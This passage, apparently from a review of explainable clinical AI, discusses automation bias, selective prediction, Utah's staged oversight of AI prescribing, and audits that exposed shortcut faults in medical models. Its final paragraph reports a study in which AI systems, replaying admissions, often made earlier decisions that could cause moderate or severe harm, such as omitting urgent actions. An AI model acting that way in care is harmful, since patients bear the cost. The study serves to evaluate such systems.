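Shading was the only style that made the work feel less demanding than plain text. The study had only five participants and their answers varied widely, so this is a hint at most. Its results also cover perceived helpfulness and workload, not whether the highlights prevented mistakes. Bars may work better in a short list of findings than under every word of an abstract. Shading is a sensible default for clinical notes, but a single color can't show whether a finding counts for or against a drug, so the display should use words for that.

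Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked which kind of explanation clinicians value. Their 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five synthetic patients whom a neural network had rated at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Participants ranked the five findings they considered most important, then saw three explanations in random order and could change their ranking after each one:

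- An attribution, computed with Integrated Gradients, scored each finding's contribution.
- A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to differ for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold.
- A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient above it.

Participants' agreement that the explanation had increased their trust was highest for attributions, averaging 0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also changed the most rankings, an average of 0.81 per explanation. Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the top few findings, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together.

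These preferences are useful for layout but weak evidence about safety. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had no wrong predictions to catch, and greater trust is a benefit only if the prediction is correct. The changes in ranking show that an explanation can alter which findings a clinician considers important. That would be harmful if the list left out the asthma.

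A display can stay short without leaving out the asthma if it limits the findings for and against propranolol separately. It can list three findings for the drug and up to three against it, so that the tremor doesn't take the asthma's place on the list. A counterfactual line can then show the model's result when it is rerun without the asthma. Ten of Rahman and colleagues' interviewees also asked for information they could act on, such as the trend in a vital sign instead of a single reading.

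### When the system withholds its advice

Software that can recognize a doubtful recommendation could withhold it from the physician, a design called selective prediction. Developers often evaluate this design by simulation, assuming that physicians who receive no advice decide as they would without the system. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

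As in the group's earlier heatmap trial, each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure with the same three possible causes. A patient could have several of them, and the clinician decided which to treat. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the model's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The results below cover only the causes for which the model's predictions were doubtful. Nearly all of those predictions were wrong.

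| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the predictions were withheld, clinicians gave unnecessary treatment about as often as they did without AI, but they still missed necessary treatments more often. They missed about as many as clinicians who saw the wrong predictions, so withholding predictions increased missed treatments only in comparison with having no AI. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be worse than giving an unnecessary one.

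Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. If so, hiding all of a patient's predictions might be safer than hiding one. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, people saw either the whole prediction or nothing, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions. A message such as "Heart failure: not assessed, please evaluate" might also work better, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording.

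Experience with decision support may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used it in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

In the experiment, the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with just enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. This favored selective prediction, because a hospital's software has to estimate which recommendations are wrong without knowing the true diagnoses.

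### How many errors get through

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. If physicians resist a share r of the wrong advice, the number of errors that pass is

$$\text{errors passed}=80\,(1-r)$$

If 80 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, physicians would accept 28 of them at the 65% resistance rate that the CORA study found overall, and 52 at the 35% rate it found when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. This calculation assumes that the physician would have been right alone in all 80 cases, that every wrong recommendation is equally easy to resist, and that a physician who rejects one then chooses correctly. It also leaves out the other 920 recommendations, some of which will correct a physician's own mistake.

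The most doubtful assumption is that the physician would have been right without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. In 120 of the readings with AI, its prediction was wrong, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93. Only 12 of those 93 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong. In the other 81, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong, so the 93 matches are not good evidence of severe automation bias. At least 81 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were wrong, so cases that were hard for the model were usually hard for the pathologists too.

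Physicians working alone might have been right in only 20 of the 80 cases and made the same mistakes in the other 60 with or without the system. In that case, 67 patients would get a wrong decision at 65% resistance and 73 at 35%, a difference of 6 patients instead of 24. Raising resistance does little for patients whose physician would have made the same mistake without the system. Those physicians need new information, such as a contraindication alert or advice from a colleague who knows more about the condition.

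### How many warnings are right

Now suppose the software warns about half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the correct ones. It gives 40 + 92 = 132 warnings, and 40 of them, or 30%, are right. The general formula, for an error rate e, a share s of wrong recommendations that trigger a warning, and a share f of correct ones that do, is

$$\text{share of warnings that are right}=\frac{s\,e}{s\,e+f\,(1-e)}$$

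When the model makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the warnings are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the software is otherwise the same, it gives 108 warnings, and 10 of them are right. Physicians who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may stop reading the warnings, so a developer should recalculate this share whenever the model improves.

Whether 132 warnings are worthwhile depends on how physicians respond to them. Suppose physicians reject 35% of wrong recommendations without a warning and 65% with one, and would have decided correctly without the advice. They would then accept 14 of the 40 wrong recommendations that carry a warning and 26 of the 40 that don't, for a total of 40. With no warnings at all, they would accept 52. The warnings therefore prevent 12 errors, or one for every 11 warnings. This estimate leaves out any correct recommendations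 that physicians reject because of a false warning.

Withholding advice based on the same signal would be harder to justify. About 70% of the withheld recommendations would be correct, compared with 11% in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and physicians would lose the benefit of all 92. A warning is therefore the better default unless the software can identify errors much more precisely.

### Recording disagreement

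A log of rejected recommendations, which many systems could keep, would miss automation bias. If a physician meant to avoid propranolol but signed the order after seeing tremor at the top of the list of highlights, the log would not distinguish them from a physician who had agreed from the start. The software should therefore store the physician's decisions before and after seeing the recommendation, along with the exact recommendation, highlights and warnings shown.

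The physician should give a reason for rejecting the recommendation or for abandoning a different first answer to follow it. A short menu keeps this quick. It could list a contraindication, a fact missing from the record, a finding the system misread, the patient's preference, and a mistake in the physician's first answer, with space for a comment. Someone then has to establish whether the physician's own answer or the system's was right, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

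Physicians' rate of disagreement with the AI also needs to be compared with their rate of disagreement with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, describes early results from Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and an analysis of each disagreement generally found mild risk. If two physicians reviewing separately would agree on 90% of prescriptions, a 99% agreement rate with the AI might mean that physicians are deferring to it.

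### Who gives the second opinion

A second clinician who sees the first physician's answer, or the system's, may adopt it. In an experiment described earlier, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The second clinician should therefore read the record and answer independently before comparing that answer with the first physician's and the system's.

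For prescriptions, the second reader could be a pharmacist. In Utah's pilots of AI refills, pharmacists can refer any AI-generated refill to a physician at the company, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A pharmacist might also have information that the hospital lacks. If the propranolol patient collects an asthma inhaler from the same pharmacy, the dispensing history could reveal asthma that nobody entered in the record.

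Using another AI model as a second reader costs less than using a person. The trial of behavioral nudges suggests that ratings from several models can help physicians, though the ratings can't help when a patient's asthma was never recorded. A hospital could use other models to choose cases for human review and reserve human second readers for disagreements that could cause serious harm.

### The time that review takes

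A physician who spends three minutes on each recommendation needs 50 hours to review 1,000. Reviewing only the 132 with warnings takes less than seven hours but misses the 40 errors, out of 80, that have no warning. The three-minute figure is illustrative. Brown and colleagues' participants took an average of 48 minutes to complete a survey on five patients, but they saw three explanations for each patient and answered many questions that a hospital would not ask.

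Rushing the review can make its failures worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct assessments more often, but it seemed to make the effect on performance more severe. One doctor told Rahman and colleagues that a tool that took a long time to read would distract from the patient.

A hospital should budget physicians' time for review before it counts the time a system saves. If physicians have 30 seconds per recommendation, they cannot search a long record for an old diagnosis, so calling their signature an independent review would be misleading. To give physicians enough time, the hospital can reduce the number of recommendations that need full review, shorten the display, or assign more staff. Safely reducing the number of full reviews requires evidence that the system performs well, and staged oversight is one way to collect it.

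### Staged oversight in Utah's acne pilot

Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that reduces physicians' review in stages. Bruce reports that the state approved software from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The software goes further than decision support, because in the later stages it sends prescriptions to the pharmacy before a physician has seen them.

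| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before issue | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | 4 weeks |
| After issue | Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Sampling | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or escalation | None stated |

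To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy also requires the software to miss none of its "hard stops", rules that block or escalate patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with known contraindications. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full human review.

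If each patient receives one prescription, physicians perform 200 reviews for the first 100 patients, 400 for the next 400, and about 100 for every 1,000 after that. This greatly reduces reviewing, but the evidence supporting the reduction is limited. If no serious event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With none among 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

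Agreement between physicians and the AI is also a weaker test of the AI than it appears. According to the state's description, physicians approve the AI's prescriptions rather than first writing their own, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. Asking physicians to choose a treatment for each of the first 100 patients before they see the AI's prescription would provide better evidence with little extra work.

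Other Utah pilots set different thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's AI for psychiatric refills to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on 250 requests they check before the refill, then more than 99% on 1,000 they check afterwards. Doctronic originally moved to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medications. A hospital should also apply its threshold to each group separately, because good results with antibiotics are weak evidence of good results with beta-blockers.

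Prescribing for acne is an easier case than most. The pilot covers eight topical medicines, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Even so, the head of the American Medical Association told reporters that AI should not practice medicine on its own. A weekly review can catch an unsuitable cream before it does much harm, but it could come too late for a patient with asthma who has already taken propranolol. A system that recommends such drugs should therefore stay at the stage where a physician approves every prescription.

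## Auditing the model across many patients

A developer can look for faults that a single case does not reveal by pooling the attributions from many patients:

1. Take several thousand patients whose records played no part in training, and compute signed attributions for each prediction.
2. Rank the findings overall and within subgroups, such as each sex, age band and hospital.
3. Compare the top findings in correct and incorrect predictions.
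4. Ask clinicians to review the findings whose rank or direction is surprising.
5. Confirm each suspicion by removing or changing the finding and running the model again.
6. Repeat the audit after every update and at regular intervals.

### Ranking and comparing the findings

The ranking needs two averages, because a finding can matter a great deal to a small number of patients. If φ is the signed attribution of finding k for patient i, N is the number of patients, and P is the group of n patients who have the finding, the averages are

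$$\text{overall}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\phi_{i,k}|,\qquad \text{when present}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in P_k}\phi_{i,k}$$

In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 patients, 800 have asthma, and a faulty model adds 0.47 to the log-odds of propranolol for each patient with asthma. Heart rate adds 0.21 for every patient. Averaged over all patients, asthma scores only 0.04, far below heart rate's 0.21, but averaged over the patients who have it, asthma scores 0.47. The positive sign reveals the fault, because asthma should lower the log-odds of propranolol.

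Signed averages can also hide a fault. If a finding raises the prediction for men and lowers it equally for women, its average contribution may be close to zero, which is one reason to repeat the ranking by subgroup. Brankovic and colleagues note that a disproportionately large role for age, race, gender or length of stay could indicate bias. They also recommend testing the ranking's stability by recomputing it on resampled data, which is quick, or by retraining the model several times, which is more thorough.

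Comparing correct with incorrect predictions can point to where the model fails. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 predictions are wrong, and some finding is among the top three in 12% of the wrong predictions but only 2% of the correct ones. The finding is then in the top three for 60 wrong and 190 correct predictions, so the model is wrong 24% of the time when it relies heavily on this finding, compared with 5% overall. The comparison works only if the recorded outcome is a fair standard for judging the predictions.

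### Finding out what surprises clinicians

Clinicians who see the model's ranking first may find reasons to accept it, so it is better to collect their expectations beforehand. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) describes a way to do this. An algorithm turns decision trees into rules, each defining a group of patients by features such as age, level of consciousness, blood oxygen and kidney function. Clinicians estimate each group's risk of death relative to all patients. The final model gives less influence to the rules for which their estimates differ most from the risk in the data.

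Reducing their influence automatically seems hasty, because the clinicians may be wrong. But a developer could use the first half of the method for a transformer by asking clinicians whether each of the 50 highest-ranked findings should raise or lower the prediction, then investigating every mismatch. Without this step, the ranking only describes the model. *Explainability in action* pooled SHAP scores and attention profiles for several health datasets without a clinician-led review, and accordingly does not claim that its rankings are clinically valid.

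### Four known faults

| Fault | What exposed it | What attention could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma appears to protect against death from pneumonia | A readable rule, and later an additive model | That the model used asthma, but not in which direction |
| A priest's visit predicts death | Probably a ranking by learned weights similar to attention | The visit's high rank |
| X-ray models read COVID-19 from image artefacts | Tests on other hospitals' images, heatmaps, generated images and swapped markers | Possibly the location of the artefacts |
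| Diagnosis codes give away the outcome | Odds ratios and importance scores from decision trees | The obvious codes, but not when staff entered them |

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several models for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method that learned readable rules produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana (2017) explains that the pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma sought care sooner and received aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, which lowered their risk. The team did not consider the neural network safe and used logistic regression instead.

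Adams (2023) points out in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* that a hospital that followed such a model would treat asthma patients at home, where they would be unlikely to get the care that had protected them. Comparing correct with incorrect predictions would not have exposed the fault, because asthma patients in the data did die less often, so the low-risk predictions counted as correct.

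Caruana, Lou and colleagues later returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model that scores each finding separately. The scores showed that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody noticed because the rule-based system had no rules about them. Training a readable model on the same data is therefore a useful addition to an audit, although that model can reveal only the patterns it learns itself.

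Pooled attention would probably have missed this error. A high average weight on asthma would have reassured a physician, who expects asthma to matter in pneumonia. Gradient-weighted attention could have done worse, because asthma lowered the predicted risk of death and the usual version sets negative contributions to zero. A signed method would have shown a negative average for asthma.

The additive model was also easier to repair. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes either setting the asthma term to zero or adding a feature that accounts for the difference and retraining. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers working with a physician edited the term so that asthma patients would get an average risk, which may still be too low for them. A transformer has no asthma term to edit, and if the developer deletes the diagnosis from the training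 data, the model may learn the same pattern from asthma inhalers.

### A priest's visit

*Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2020) describes the intensive care model that used priests' visits. The model is a recurrent network trained on every chart entry, lab result and fluid output from the first 48 hours of intensive care, without selecting variables, which gave it 31,913 possible tokens. It combines each hour's events using learned weights, which also rank the variables.

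Besides the visits, instructions about resuscitation and the assignment of consent to a next of kin strongly predicted death. Deasy and colleagues call such predictors tautologies because they reflect what the staff already expect. The researchers do not explain how they found these predictors, but they present the ranking as a way for clinicians to recognize and ignore them.

Of the four cases, this one suits attention best. A developer can see that a priest's visit is not a cause of death without knowing whether it raised or lowered the prediction, so an unsigned ranking is enough. But an odd item near the top is not always a fault. In the thirteenth hour of one patient's stay, when staff had recorded only six readings, the model gave priority to an entry for no known drug allergies. Some item must rank first even when none is informative, so a developer should check whether the odd item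 also ranks highly in busier hours.

### COVID-19 and the edges of X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained convolutional networks the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any difference in how the two sources produced their images therefore also separated positive from negative cases. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

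DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause in three steps. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark left and right. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, changed the letters and edges as well as the lungs. Finally, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, which changed the prediction significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

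An audit should not skip the swap, because a heatmap alone is inconclusive. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found highlights on diseased areas as well as on tubes, monitor wires and annotations, but could describe the highlights on those objects only as possible shortcuts. Attention maps from a vision transformer would also need to be confirmed with the swap. To pool the maps across patients, a developer could measure the share of each map that falls outside the lungs, since the letters do not appear in the same place on every image.

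DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on it could still do well on outside images.

### Diagnosis codes that leak the answer

Label leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the outcome that will not be available when the model makes its prediction. Hospitals finalize diagnosis codes after discharge, so the codes for a hospital stay can reveal how it ended.

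*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV. Using only these codes, three simple models predicted death in hospital with areas under the ROC curve of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that used much more of the record. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, one for brain death by 113, and one for a palliative care encounter by 98. A model cannot use these codes on the day of admission, yet 37 of 92 published studies that predicted events within a hospital stay used such codes, even though the database's documentation warns against it.

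A pooled attention ranking with brain death near the top would probably have raised the same suspicion. Other leaks look clinically plausible. Acute respiratory failure was among the four most important codes in both tree-based models, and a physician would accept it as a reason to predict death. Whether it leaks depends on when staff entered it, and no attribution shows that time. The list clinicians review should therefore include the time the software stored each finding. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on this time and warn that even "present on admission" flags are assigned after coding.

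Treatments can leak the answer as well. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics for sepsis, which indicate that a physician already suspects it. In the autism screening datasets that *Label leakage unmasked* examined, the questionnaire answers used as inputs also determined the label. Clinicians would find all of those answers relevant, so a review of the top findings would be unlikely to catch the problem.

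### Repeating the audit

Drift is a change over time in the patients, the records or the model that makes earlier test results unreliable. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that how well predicted risks matched actual rates shifted for delirium and sepsis. The researchers suspect the labels were partly responsible, because they came from discharge codes, which changes in coding policy can affect. The labels for their kidney injury model came from lab values, which are less exposed to such changes. The study tracked the models' behavior rather than their attributions, so the case for monitoring attributions rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

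Two comparisons help separate the possible causes. Running the old and new versions of a model on the same stored records shows what the update changed. Running one version on last year's and this year's patients shows what changed in the data. In both comparisons, the developer should investigate a finding only if its score changes more than it does when the data are resampled.

Raw attention is a poor signal of model drift. If a hospital starts to record vital signs twice as often, the average attention weight on an asthma diagnosis may fall because more tokens share the total. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that retraining can also change attention weights greatly while predictions stay almost the same. Signed attributions can shift for harmless reasons too, so a developer should confirm any apparent drift with deletion tests before changing the model.

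### Ghassemi, Cinà and the burden of proof

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health that explanations can help people develop and audit AI systems but should not justify individual decisions. Holm (2023) sets out the reasoning in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Physicians have to guess what in the marked area of a heatmap influenced the model's output, an objection Chanda and colleagues later raised about images of moles. Confidence in the model should come instead from "thorough and rigorous validation" in diverse populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalized groups are not harmed disproportionately. Medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody understands if randomized trials have shown they work.

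Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection to individual explanations applies mainly to images. Unlike a pixel, an entry for glucose or body mass index has a meaning of its own, so a physician can consider whether it is a sensible basis for a prediction. Physicians can also report anything odd they notice, which may help the developer find a fault that affects many patients.

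Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between explanation and validation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can demand both. Trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and can quickly become outdated. Explanations could rule out implausible models before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues answer the comparison with drugs by noting that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because some devices fail in ways their users have to understand.

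Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger argument so far about decisions on individual patients. Even when an attention display names a finding, it doesn't show whether that finding raised or lowered the prediction, and trials have not reliably shown that highlights help physicians reject wrong advice. Cinà and colleagues are right that validation can miss serious faults. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on further patients from the same hospitals, since asthma patients there did survive more often. A randomized trial might have exposed the fault, but only after some asthma patients had been sent home on the model's advice.

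Holm defends explanations for a different reason, which is that patients need them to share in decisions. If a system ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a patient with cancer, she needs to know why, and validating the system cannot provide that explanation. An attention display would help her only if it were faithful, and even then it would list findings without the reasoning that connects them to surgery.

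Neither side disputes the value of explanations for auditing. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* calls debugging and sanity checking the most defensible role for explanations. Auditors have time to test a suspicion, and if an explanation misleads them, they can find out by rerunning the model before any patient is affected.

### What pooled attributions miss

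Rare errors are hard to see in averages. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, an audit of 5,000 patients has only a 39% chance of including at least one affected patient, and a single patient would hardly change any ranking. Developers have to search for dangerous errors directly, for example by listing every patient for whom the model recommended a drug that is contraindicated for them on its label.

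Reviewers can miss a model's faults when they share them. If physicians at a hospital have long undertreated one group of patients, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. The attributions may show this accurately, but reviewers from the same hospital may see nothing surprising in them. The developer is more likely to notice the problem by bringing in reviewers from elsewhere and comparing outcomes between groups.

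Pooling data from more patients does not reveal a finding that nobody recorded, because the finding is missing from both the model's input and the explanation. It is also hard to notice that a system failed to recommend something when the explanation only ranks the reasons for what it did recommend.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited decisions instead of attributions. They replayed hospital admissions step by step, giving each AI system only the information available at the time, and rated every decision for potential harm. A language model did most of the rating, and physicians rated a sample to calibrate the results. Among cardiology cases from one hospital, 55.2% of those in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In most of the failures, the system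 omitted an urgent action or settled on a diagnosis too early.
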